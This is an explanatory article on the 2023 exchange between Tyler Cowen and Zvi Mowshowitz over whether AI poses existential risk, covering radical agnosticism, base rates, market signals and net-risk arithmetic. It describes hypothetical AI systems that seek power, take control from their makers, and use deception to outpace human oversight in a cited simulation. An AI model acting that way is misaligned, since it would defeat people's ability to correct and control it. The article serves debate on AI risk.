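# Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to Tyler Cowen on AI and existential risk

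## What did Tyler Cowen argue about AI in March 2023?

In March 2023 the American economist Tyler Cowen published a blog post arguing that society should keep developing AI even though nobody can predict where it will lead. Zvi Mowshowitz answered within days, quoting the post at length and commenting on it passage by passage. Other writers joined in, Cowen replied to some of them, and Mowshowitz returned to the dispute in later posts. The two men agree on most questions of technology and economic policy, so their dispute is about whether AI is an exception.

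Cowen is a professor at George Mason University and directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. He co-founded the economics blog Marginal Revolution and hosts the podcast Conversations with Tyler. He also runs Emergent Ventures, which gives grants to people with unusual projects.

Mowshowitz writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. It mainly consists of long, numbered round-ups of the week's AI news, and between them he writes detailed replies to other people's essays.

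An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner defined it more narrowly as making a system reliably do what its human operator commands, and he compared the problem to keeping command and control over nuclear weapons. People who worry about AGI mostly worry that someone will build it before anyone knows how to align it.

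Cowen's post appeared in a week when OpenAI had just released GPT-4, then its newest model, and an open letter was calling for a moratorium on training anything more powerful. In *AI #5*, his round-up for that week, Mowshowitz, who publishes under his first name, Zvi, summarized Cowen's case as radical agnosticism plus the thought that "things are going to get disrupted anyway and what about China?" The summary is flippant but covers the main parts of the argument.

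### The argument step by step

Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) is short and moves quickly. Slowed down, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history". Their country dominated much of the world and kept them physically safe, and no truly radical technological change came along.
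2. AI ends the second of those conditions, and the wars over Ukraine or Taiwan may end the first. Hardly anyone is ready for this. Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, but he also expects a lot of bad.
3. Nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea what would follow, and the same goes for fire. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. It also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Anyone replaying history would still take it. People can forecast the short-term effects of such technologies, imperfectly, but not the medium or long term.
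4. So every specific story about where AGI leads is unlikely, extinction included. Cowen calls the right attitude "radical agnosticism". He adds a diagnosis of the pessimists: destruction is easier to describe than a working future order, so the longer people argue about the future from a blank slate, the gloomier they get.
5. The calm is ending whatever anyone decides. A critic might ask who would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Cowen answers that staying on the ground, an "ongoing stasis", isn't available, which leaves only the question of whether people get something for their trouble.
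6. With AI they do. Intelligence becomes cheap and widely available, it can help against other existential risks, and it may prolong American leadership a little. Waiting might hand the alignment problem to China, and Cowen sees no prospect of an international agreement when governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization.
7. Therefore "we should take the plunge". A civilisation that shrank from more intelligence would, he suspects, lack the confidence to survive anyway.

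Cowen writes that he favours constructive work on alignment, as he favours work to improve any technology, and that he has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures. He never says that AI is safe, but he rejects debating the pessimists scenario by scenario, which he thinks gives an illusion of predictability.

Cowen's agnosticism alone doesn't support going ahead or stopping. His case for going ahead rests on his claim that the old stability is over and on the benefits he lists. Those benefits are forecasts too, and one of them, help against other existential risks, is hardly short-term, so his agnosticism can't be total. The most charitable reading is probably that he thinks we can learn from history that big new technologies tend to be good on balance, after a lot of trouble, but very little about any particular path.

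### The growth ethic behind the post

Mowshowitz read the post as applying Cowen's 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments* to AI, and the book explains much of it. It starts from an old puzzle in economics, which is how to tell whether a policy improves things overall when almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off. In his summary of the book for Cato Unbound (2019), Cowen answers that one comparison is easy, because life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone in it. If so, the policies to support are those that raise sustainable economic growth, within limits set by absolute human rights. Cowen defines wealth more broadly than GDP, to include leisure and the environment.

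Small differences in growth matter a great deal because they compound. If a country's annual growth rises by two percentage points, after 55.5 years its income is about three times what it would otherwise have been (1.02^55.5 ≈ 3). Had the United States grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living. Cowen also refuses to give people's well-being less weight because they live later. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, recorded in September 2018, he pointed out that an ordinary discount rate of 5 or 7 percent can make a nickel today worth more than the survival of the world some centuries from now.

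Cowen takes seriously the problem of how to choose when the far future matters so much and nobody can foresee it. Even stopping at a traffic light shifts the timing of other people's days, which changes which children they conceive and eventually who governs whom. He replies that a large enough goal stands above "the froth of the uncertainty". His 2006 paper *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* argues similarly that some short-run benefits are big enough to pursue even when estimates of the long run have a very high variance. For the distant future itself, the best policy in most settings is to build good institutions and norms, which help in many futures that nobody can describe in advance.

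Cowen's argument that we should "take the plunge" on AI has a similar structure, with a large, visible benefit and uncertain later consequences. But he wrote in the 2006 paper that having even a slight idea about some major consequences weakens the case for letting uncertainty override judgement about consequences. That qualification is relevant here because Mowshowitz thinks he has a fairly good idea of what happens when machines outthink people.

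In a 2018 interview, Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours pressed Cowen on existential risk, asking why he concentrated on the rate of growth rather than on making sure it never drops to zero. Cowen said that the word "sustainable" already covers this, and that growth and stability mostly go together. He argued that poor countries get conquered and that a stagnant America would have less to spend on stopping an asteroid. Earlier drafts of the book had much more on existential risk, but he cut that material because other books had covered it. He did not repudiate any of it.

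He then conceded that the rule of maximising growth no longer applies if civilised society may well end quite soon, because growth would not have long to compound. Mowshowitz's case against the 2023 post amounts to saying that AGI could put us in that situation.

In 2018, Cowen was asked on Conversations with Tyler about genetic engineering that could redesign human personality. He recommended deep agnosticism and concluded that people should probably be "more worried than cheering", because civilisation was on an acceptable course and this might be an event bigger than nuclear weapons. In his 2023 post he was also agnostic about AI, but he encouraged people to proceed with it. Perhaps the difference is that by then he no longer thought the existing course could last.

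Cowen's second answer is closer to the AI post. He imagined that the world could escape nuclear destruction only by becoming a society of hobbits. He said that nobody could bring this about without brutal totalitarianism, and that trying might make war more likely. Slamming on the brakes would send the car off the cliff, he argued, so we should make the dangerous technology safer instead. He took a similar position in 2023, when he rejected stasis and funded alignment research.

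### What Cowen had already said about AI risk

Three months before the post, Cowen (2022) explained where he disagreed with effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. He was giving an online talk for the University of St Andrews on 15 December 2022, titled *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism*. He admired the movement but thought it focused too much on existential risk, particularly from AI.

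He considered war, above all nuclear war, a larger risk than AGI. Even if it left survivors, it could set civilisation back by millennia and leave them unable to deal with a threat such as an approaching comet. He thought the chance in any one year was small, but the risk adds up over time. For illustration, a risk of one in a thousand per year becomes about 63 percent over a thousand years (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>). He doubted that the world as we know it would last that long, so he gave little weight to visions of trillions of people settling the galaxy. He said that such reasoning had begun to look like Pascal's wager.

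Cowen could see a case for stopping all AI progress if someone could stop it in every country at once. Since nobody can, he argued, the choice is whether the United States or China comes first, and he wanted the United States to go ahead at full speed.

Cowen was also more pessimistic about alignment than he sounded in March. He suspected that people who obsess over it had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the terrible things AI could do. He also doubted that alignment would work. Even if it succeeded in 97 percent of cases, which would be phenomenal, the remaining 3 percent of systems could still reproduce and take over if they were capable enough.

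That last point is odd for an agnostic, because it is a short argument for expecting disaster from powerful AI, much like the ones pessimists make. Ranking nuclear war above AGI also means comparing the probabilities of distant events. By December, Cowen had already made the China argument and said that a global brake was impossible, but he emphasized only in the March post that no one can say much about AI's longer-term dangers.

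### How much Mowshowitz concedes

Mowshowitz accepts nearly everything Cowen says about technology in general. He agrees that printing, fire, agriculture, steam engines and almost every other invention of the last 10,000 years were good. He says that even the technologies societies have managed to suppress were mostly worth having, with exceptions such as bioweapons and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He wants more growth and less regulation nearly everywhere, and complains that America stops people from building houses and clean energy projects and from trying new medicines.

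In March 2023, Mowshowitz expected great things from GPT-4 and judged its direct risks "fully acceptable, except for the risk of what comes after". He had no hope of preventing GPT-5, so he and Cowen agreed that nobody was going to keep the world as it was.

Mowshowitz doesn't accept that people had been living in a bubble outside history. Within his own lifetime, they had gone from rotary telephones to spending most of their day on phones and computers. He argues that Covid changed ordinary life in March 2020 faster than any earlier event had, almost entirely for the worse, and he counts that as living in history. He also doesn't think American hegemony is the main reason Americans are physically safe. If people have been coping with upheaval all along, the end of a supposed calm is a weaker reason to accept a serious risk of ruin.

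Mowshowitz's central objection applies only once AI passes some threshold of capability. Earlier inventions were tools, and people decided how to use them. He argues that an AI would by default take over those decisions if it were smarter and faster than its makers, could copy itself, and had been given a goal. He expects most of the futures it might bring about to be terrible by human standards. Although he doesn't put the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, he considers it the natural default and thinks a good record with tools is little evidence of what would happen past that threshold.

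### The exchange by date

- 27 March 2023: Cowen publishes his post. The date comes from an aggregator's entry, Upcarta's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023).
- By 30 March 2023: Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the title being his name for inferring that things will be fine from the premise that nobody knows how they will go. Mowshowitz and the economics writer Noah Smith have responded too, and Cowen has answered Alexander. A blog post of that day, Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023), lists all of these.
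- Shortly before 5 April 2023: Alexander announces in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that he has answered Cowen's answer.
- Undated, soon after the post: Aschenbrenner publishes his reply, having debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference. He reports Cowen's complaint that Alexander and Mowshowitz had offered no historical analysis and had not addressed the China argument. As regards Mowshowitz, the part about China is hard to sustain, since his reply discusses it for several paragraphs.
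- Early May 2023: The Free Press reprints the post as Cowen (2023), in the week that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google and warns about AI.
- 15 May 2023: Cowen appears on Russ Roberts's podcast, in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to the episode description that Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, passed on to his readers, he argues that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state.
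- November 2023: Cowen writes a column on whether AI would lower existential risk overall.
- Undated: in an interview with *The Point*, which The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes, he says he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world".

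## Does radical uncertainty favour going ahead?

Mowshowitz ended his March 2023 reply by listing five disagreements with Cowen, the first three of which are about what anyone can know in advance. He gives particular disaster scenarios much higher odds than Cowen does. He thinks most of the other ways powerful AI could go are bad too. He also thinks people can make useful predictions beyond the short term, which he takes Cowen to deny.

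The scenarios in the first disagreement are familiar. An AI improves its own design until it is far more capable than its makers, or it seeks power because power helps with whatever they built it to do, or it takes over before anyone realises it is trying to. Mowshowitz doesn't think these possibilities are remote, but he says he isn't relying on them to explain his worry. His main argument belongs to the second disagreement, and he intends it to hold even if every detailed scenario is wrong.

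Cowen's agnosticism is most persuasive against detailed stories. In his Marginal Revolution post, he calls all specific scenarios "pretty unlikely", which is true of almost anything described in enough detail. But unlikely scenarios can add up. If AI could end in disaster in a hundred mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.5 percent, the chance of disaster would be 50 percent. Whether to go ahead depends on how likely good and bad outcomes are overall, and Cowen's point about specific scenarios doesn't settle that.

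### The argument for losing control by default

Mowshowitz's argument has five steps:

1. Someone builds an AI that is more intelligent than people, works faster and can make copies of itself.
2. Someone gives it a goal. Perhaps powerful AI needn't be an agent, a system that acts in the world to achieve something, but people won't leave it at that. In March 2023 they were already building tools to turn GPT into one.
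3. For almost any ambitious goal, the most reliable way to achieve it is to take control of the future, provided the system is able to.
4. It will be able to, because much more powerful things take over from much less powerful ones.
5. So people lose control by default. Unless something goes very right, the AI then destroys nearly everything they value.

The system may or may not improve itself along the way. Mowshowitz is less sure of all this than he is that nothing travels faster than light, but almost as sure as he is that raising a price lowers the quantity sold.

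Step 2 has held up well, since companies now sell AI agents as ordinary products. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the best-known alternative in his book *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Alexander discussed in *Book Review* (2019). Drexler imagined a superhuman version of Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and multilingual puns but does not have the goal of taking over the world, or even of getting better at translating. A great many such services could exist before any superintelligent agent did. Mowshowitz can accept all of that and still say that someone will build the agent. Drexler's picture helps more if the services arrive early enough for people to use them to contain the agent.

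The blog Further or Alternatively rejected the idea that AI would have dangerous aims. It divided dangers into those that can hurt people when left to themselves, such as hippos, smallpox and asteroids, and those that hurt people only when somebody uses them badly, such as knives and grand pianos. The blogger put AI in the second group because computers had become enormously better at chess, drawing and essays without ever objecting to being switched off. Microsoft had easily reined in even its Bing chatbot, which talked as if it had feelings.

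That record ended in March 2023 and mostly covered programs that answered one prompt at a time. Mowshowitz's argument is about systems beyond some threshold of capability, and he expects the safety methods that work below it to fail at the worst possible moment. This answers the blogger, but if good behaviour below the threshold counts for so little, it's hard to say what anyone could observe beforehand that would show Mowshowitz to be wrong.

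Step 4 is where I'd expect most economists to get off, if a stranger to the debate asked one.

Being cleverer doesn't always bring control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they couldn't control or wipe out the mice around them. Defenders of the argument reply that intelligence has to pass a certain level before it brings that kind of power, and that humans have passed it. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, similarly criticise the idea of an "intelligence explosion", comparing it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Horsepower did rise sharply, but many other changes may have mattered just as much.

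Their point is about economic growth, but it also applies to control. A brilliant AI would still need money, factories, time for experiments and people willing to cooperate. Copying itself would help with some of these, and people may provide the rest because the AI is useful to them. Step 4 is therefore plausible, but it is a claim about how the world works and doesn't follow from the meaning of "intelligent".

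### Fire and Prometheus

Cowen asked how well anyone predicted the final effects of fire. Mowshowitz answers that a broad prediction would have been quite accurate. Someone could have said that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and increasingly destroy what other animals value. Even without specifics, a chimpanzee could have known from this prediction that fire would be bad for chimpanzees.

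He finds the same prediction in the myth of Prometheus. In the version he learned, the Greek gods forbade humans to have fire because it would let them grow steadily more capable and displace the gods, as the gods had displaced the Titans. He also thinks an observer early in the Industrial Revolution could have foreseen that industrial powers would dominate the world.

Hindsight weakens these examples. The Greeks told the story long after people had mastered fire, and Mowshowitz chose his cases knowing how they had turned out. Broad predictions from simple premises can also fail. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep most people near subsistence, but living standards rose enormously over the next two centuries. The examples do show that someone can be right about who ends up in charge without knowing any of the details, which is all Mowshowitz needs them to show.

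Cowen makes broad predictions himself, including that AI will do more good than harm. According to the Cato Institute, he has also signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could bring enormous wealth and large-scale job losses. The statement is hedged, but someone who thought AI's effects were entirely unpredictable would have little reason to sign it.

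### Does agnosticism favour the pessimists?

Mowshowitz also argues that agnosticism counts against Cowen's position. If people really know nothing about what a world run by AI would be like, they should consider the whole range of possible arrangements of matter, or of possible minds and their values. Nearly all of these contain little that humans would care about, so true agnosticism should lead people to expect a very bad outcome.

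The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Good worlds are vanishingly rare if one counts arrangements of atoms, but they are two out of three if one counts a short list of outcomes, such as "people stay in charge", "AI rules kindly" and "AI rules badly". Being uncertain gives no reason to prefer either way of counting. Someone who counted arrangements of atoms in 1440 would also have expected disaster from the printing press, since most of them were just as worthless then.

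Mowshowitz replies to the last point that Earth suits humans because human intelligence has been shaping it, with no rival intelligence pushing the other way, and he expects AI to change that. But this reply relies on his earlier argument that people will lose control, and the count of possible worlds adds little to that argument. Developers also don't pick minds at random. They train AI on human writing and try to correct the behaviour they dislike. Whether that training gives an AI acceptable values is the alignment problem, which nobody can solve by counting possible minds.

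### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Alexander, replying in Astral Codex Ten, disputed that uncertainty is reassuring. He said he had trouble working out the strong version of Cowen's case, and he tried three reconstructions.

On the first, things very rarely kill off humanity, so without strong evidence people should stick with a very low base rate. Alexander asks the reader to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, and nobody would find that comforting. There is no base rate for alien starships, and he thinks there isn't one for AI that outthinks people either. Anyone who wants one has to choose a reference class, meaning the set of past cases to compare with, and the choice settles the answer:

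| Reference class | Past cases | Cases that ended in extinction | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions since agriculture | about 100 | none of them killed humanity | about 0% |
| More intelligent successor species | about a dozen | in all of them the successor wiped out its predecessor | about 100% |

Both rows have problems. The zero in the first row was guaranteed, because living people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived. Nor can a hundred safe cases establish a risk of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 1 percent, which is a lot for human extinction. In the second row, some of the species probably evolved into their successors rather than being killed off by them, and many people alive today carry Neanderthal DNA. Alexander doesn't endorse either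 figure. He objects that Cowen relies on the first class without arguing that it's the right one.

The second reconstruction is that there are, say, a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one, so its probability is 1 percent. Alexander lists ways the starship story could end. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, they might want to buy uranium, or the ship might be an empty husk. He could push the estimate below half a percent by inventing more endings, but that wouldn't make anyone safer.

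On the third, people should treat a danger as having zero probability until someone proves it is real. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans. Nobody had yet studied the question, and it did spread that way.

Mowshowitz thinks people who can't prove something either way have to make a best guess, and his own is a 33 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher said 5 to 10 percent, and complains that Cowen offers only the phrase "distant possibility", which could mean almost anything.

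Alexander then goes a little too far himself when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. If a ball is red, blue or green and nobody knows which, his rule gives each colour 50 percent, for a total of 150 percent. This is the same problem he found in counting starship endings. His 33 percent doesn't depend on the rule, though, because he says he reached it by thinking about the question for a long time.

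According to Astral Codex Ten, Cowen and Alexander later argued partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood Cowen's original post. Cowen had some grounds for complaint, because the words "Therefore, it'll be fine" are Alexander's, placed between two passages quoted from Cowen, and Cowen had predicted plenty of trouble. But Cowen also wrote that the risk from AGI "simply should not impress you very much", because it was only one distant possibility among many. That advice makes sense only if the risk is small, and we can't infer that from uncertainty alone.

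### Boarding the aeroplane

Cowen answered the aeroplane question by saying that nobody can stay on the ground. Mowshowitz says he wouldn't board even if he were 90 percent confident of a safe landing. If someone told him he would have to fly eventually, he would work on air safety and build a different plane. He doesn't think the need for everyone to fly some day justifies putting everyone on this plane now.

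This is a good answer if waiting makes the plane safer and someone can keep it on the ground. Cowen doubts that anyone can, partly because of China. So the analogy doesn't settle whether to go ahead, but it shows that the odds of a safe landing matter even to passengers who have no choice. Mowshowitz allows that there may be no way out, and that people may have to do "the most dangerous thing that has ever been done" with heavy hearts. But he rejects treating a risk of 50 percent as undefined and therefore almost zero.

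### Cowen's demand for a model

*Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes what Cowen told the EconTalk podcast in May 2023 about what would help to persuade him. He said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world, and as far as he could tell, nobody had produced one in some 20 years of discussion. With Covid and climate change, he said, people can judge a model's assumptions and test it against data. He wanted the worriers to "join the discourse of science", which for him includes peer review.

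One commenter responded by building a simple simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's capacity to oversee it. By the commenter's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. That seems fair, since the collapse follows from the modeller's assumptions about deception and oversight. Another commenter pointed to a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the risk into a series of conditions that must all hold, but doubted that Cowen would like it.

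A similar model called MTAIR was put forward in a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. It estimates in turn how likely developers are to build advanced AI that can plan, how likely that AI is to be misaligned, how likely it is to do damage once deployed, and whether people could recover. Some of the numbers can come from detailed technical models, but others have to come from expert judgement. The sceptical response was that an economist wouldn't count expert opinion as a model. Cowen probably wanted a model that predicts how AI companies, regulators, hackers and the AIs themselves would act, given their incentives.

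Cowen's demand for a mathematical model is hard to reconcile with his agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of a transformative technology, a model of them would mostly give false precision, as another commenter objected. Cowen also considers nuclear war a greater danger than AGI, yet nobody has a reliable equation for whether a government will start one. People judge that risk from history, war games and expert opinion.

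The demand for a model still has some merit. Writing a model forces people to state assumptions that they can leave vague in an essay. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of such a risk can reasonably give it something like a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe by default. If such first guesses are about right on average, most of the risks should turn out to be harmless on closer study, but the estimate stays at 10 percent for those nobody can study. This suggests that part of the figure for AI reflects a lack of analysis, though it doesn't show that the figure is too high.

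Economists have since published formal work. Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, on the trade-off between growth and existential risk, appeared in 2024 in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a peer-reviewed journal. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified even if future generations are given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025; the term is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) also concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety.

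These papers don't give Cowen the model he asked for, because they don't derive the probability of disaster from a process that would lead to it. Jones starts from the estimates of many experts, who put the risk over the next decade at 0.3 percent or more. That 0.3 percent is roughly the mortality risk that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address during Covid. But the papers weaken the case for dismissing a risk because it is small and uncertain. On Jones's figures, even a 1 percent risk would justify an enormous effort, though he is calculating how much to spend on work to reduce the risk, which Cowen also supports, and not whether to halt AI.

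### What market prices can show

According to *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), Cowen also argues that people who expect AI to do huge damage should prove their sincerity by shorting the market, which means betting that share prices will fall. But they would benefit only if prices fell early enough for them to spend the winnings before everyone died. Others say that worriers should instead buy AI shares, since an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would probably make its owners rich first.

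Share prices are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models investors who pay extra for AI shares as protection against being displaced by AI. Extinction risk partly offsets this premium, because AI is most dangerous in the same futures where it produces enormous growth. Investors could therefore be quite worried about extinction even when AI shares are expensive.

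Interest rates look more promising. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that both good and bad AI should raise them. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information.) People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. A textbook approximation shows how this works:

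real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × growth in consumption

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1 percent, γ is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent with no extinction risk and 8 percent with an extinction risk of 5 percent a year.

Real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low when they wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it, and that markets were "decisively rejecting" its arrival within ten years. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

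*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Decker, 2025), which appeared on Cowen's blog, argues that rates could fall instead. Growth can mean new and better goods as well as more of the same ones. If a dollar will buy much better things after AGI, people may want to save more now, which could lower interest rates.

Even if Chow and his colleagues are right about the direction, interest rates can't settle the dispute between Cowen and Mowshowitz. In the example above, growth of 7 percent with no risk of extinction also produces a rate of 8 percent. A rise would suggest that investors expected an enormous change, but it wouldn't show whether they expected a good or bad one. The low rates were also evidence about when powerful AI would arrive, whereas Mowshowitz's argument is about what happens once it does.

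## Would AI remove more existential risk than it adds?

In March 2023, Cowen listed help against other existential risks among AI's benefits. By November he had made it a separate argument. On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and press reports linked the dismissal to worries about safety. The next day, Cowen (2023) wrote in *Sam Altman’s Ouster and the AI Safety Debate* that AI was no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, stray asteroids or nuclear war.

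Cowen's central claim in the column, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted in full, is that AI is "more likely to lower than to raise net existential risks". He argues that people need better science to limit the several dangers that could already end civilisation, and that strong AI is one way to get it. Terrorists might use AI to make a bioweapon, but Cowen thinks the internet had already made bioterrorism a major worry, and AI may also help with defences and cures. He finds the path without AI "hardly comforting".

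He then concedes that nobody can scientifically measure whether AI raises or lowers total existential risk. He simply prefers a world with more intelligence and science. He also says he is optimistic about alignment, although in his St Andrews talk eleven months earlier he had doubted that it would work.

AI can remove at most the background risk, meaning existential risk from everything other than AI. If the background risk of civilisation ending this century is 5 percent and AI's own risk is 6 percent, then AI raises the total even if it immediately eliminates every other danger. So Cowen's claim depends on AI's own risk being small compared with the background risk, and it isn't enough for AI to be no more dangerous than nuclear war.

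### What Mowshowitz says about other risks

In March 2023, Mowshowitz quoted Cowen's sentence about other existential risks but didn't answer it. He discussed the question most fully in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, which he wrote shortly before Cowen's column. Cowen had linked to a claim that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, now regretted his focus on AI risk. In the interview that claim was based on, Bostrom still wanted people to worry somewhat more about AI than they did. But he had started to fear that they would come to worry too much and never build advanced AI, which he thought would be tragic.

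Bostrom also gave a more precise version of the net-risk argument than Cowen's. Suppose humanity develops synthetic biology, then molecular nanotechnology, then superintelligent AI, and has to survive all three, each of which could kill everyone. If AI comes first and goes well, it can deal with the other two dangers. With a 10 percent risk at each stage, the chance of surviving all three is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 73 percent, compared with 90 percent if AI comes first. But Bostrom added that people need time to prepare for AI. In this example, putting AI first stops being worthwhile if rushing raises the risk from AI above 27 percent.

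Mowshowitz finds this reasonable and thinks everyone should agree that AGI could prevent other catastrophes. He says the only dispute is over how much risk from AI is worth accepting in return. He would care more about whether AGI arrives before synthetic biology or nanotechnology if either of those looked close. Unless AI speeds them up, he expects it to be decades before either worries him more than nuclear war does.

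He also thinks the AI of 2023 was making these other dangers worse, and that AI would continue to do so roughly until AGI, after which people would have either much bigger problems or good solutions. But if AI short of AGI helps people make weapons and can't yet protect anyone from them, a long pause just before AGI would be especially dangerous. He would need to argue for pausing earlier, or for using the pause to strengthen defences.

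If the only alternative were never building AGI, Mowshowitz would accept some risk above 2 percent to build it, but far below 50 percent and far below his own estimate of the danger. If the alternative were a ten-year delay, he should insist on a much lower risk, since AGI could still be built afterwards.

One commenter on the post objected that even this way of counting is too favorable to AI. Most dangers have other remedies, and some of those carry no existential risk of their own. Colonies off Earth, for example, would protect humanity against most pandemics. AI should get credit only for the risk it removes beyond what those remedies would remove anyway. That's right in principle, though self-sufficient colonies may take a very long time to build, and AI might be needed to make them affordable.

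Cowen's column mentions asteroids, as did the AI researcher Andrew Ng in June 2023, when he listed them with pandemics and climate change as reasons to speed up AI. Mowshowitz was blunter then, replying that anyone who brings up asteroids in this context isn't doing the maths.

### How much safer would waiting have to make AI?

The price can be worked out for a simple case. Let r be the background risk per year, T the length of a delay in years, a the chance of an AI catastrophe if someone builds AGI now, and b the chance if they build it after the delay. Waiting improves the odds of survival if

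(1 − r)<sup>T</sup> × (1 − b) > 1 − a

The left side is the chance of surviving the delay and then surviving AI. The table uses a ten-year delay as an illustration and shows the value b must be below for waiting to be worthwhile.

| AI risk if built now (a) | r = 0.01% a year | r = 0.1% a year | r = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.005% | waiting never pays |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
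| 50% | just under 50% | 49.5% | 44.7% |

If AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, delaying AI by ten years reduces total risk if safety work in that time cuts AI's risk by about a tenth. With a background risk of 1 percent a year, the work would have to remove nearly all of AI's risk. If AI's risk is only 1 percent, there is almost nothing to gain from a delay, even at the lower background risk. Cowen's hurry makes sense if AI is that safe, but someone who thinks the risk is 50 percent should wait even for modest progress.

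The calculation depends on the assumptions that the delay itself doesn't change r and that AI that goes well removes later risks equally in both cases. Either assumption could be wrong. A country that gave up growth might become poorer and less stable, as Cowen fears, but governments that learned to cooperate on AI might also handle pandemics better. The calculation also covers only humanity's survival, so it leaves out, for example, the people a new medicine would have saved during those ten years.

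The 2022 paper *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* concludes that delaying superintelligent AI tends to reduce total risk if AI's risk is high compared with the sum of the other risks, and tends to increase it if AI's risk is comparatively low. But relative size isn't enough, because if b equals a, waiting only adds ten more years of background risk, however dangerous AI is. The paper also mentions that delay could make b higher than a. War might break out, or chips might pile up, so that AI improves very suddenly once development resumes.

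Mowshowitz knows that time alone doesn't help. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had run polls in which people reliably preferred a ten-year delay to letting one group build AGI first. In *AI 40 a vision from Vitalik*, Mowshowitz answered, "Ten years later you have the same problem." His case for waiting depends on people using the time well. He agrees with Buterin that they should invest in pandemic prevention and resilient supply chains, which would also lower r without anyone building AGI.

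### How large is the background risk?

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, with unaligned AI alone at one in ten. His figures for everything else add up to about 9 percent, or just under 0.1 percent a year. Nearly all of that 9 percent comes from engineered pandemics and other technologies, including ones nobody has thought of yet. He put the risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000, from supervolcanoes at one in 10,000, and from asteroids and comets at one in a million.

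Forecasters with good track records are much less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median "superforecaster" gave a 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI. Specialists in the various risks gave medians of 6 percent and 3 percent. Subtracting the AI median from the overall median is a rough method, but it suggests a background risk of about 0.008 percent a year by the superforecasters' estimates and 0.04 percent by the specialists'.

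None of these figures comes near 1 percent a year, which would add up to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a century. They don't support Cowen's argument very well. On Ord's numbers, AI couldn't lower the total risk this century even if it immediately removed every other risk. It could lower the total on the superforecasters' numbers, but it would have to remove about three fifths of the background risk just to offset the risk it adds.

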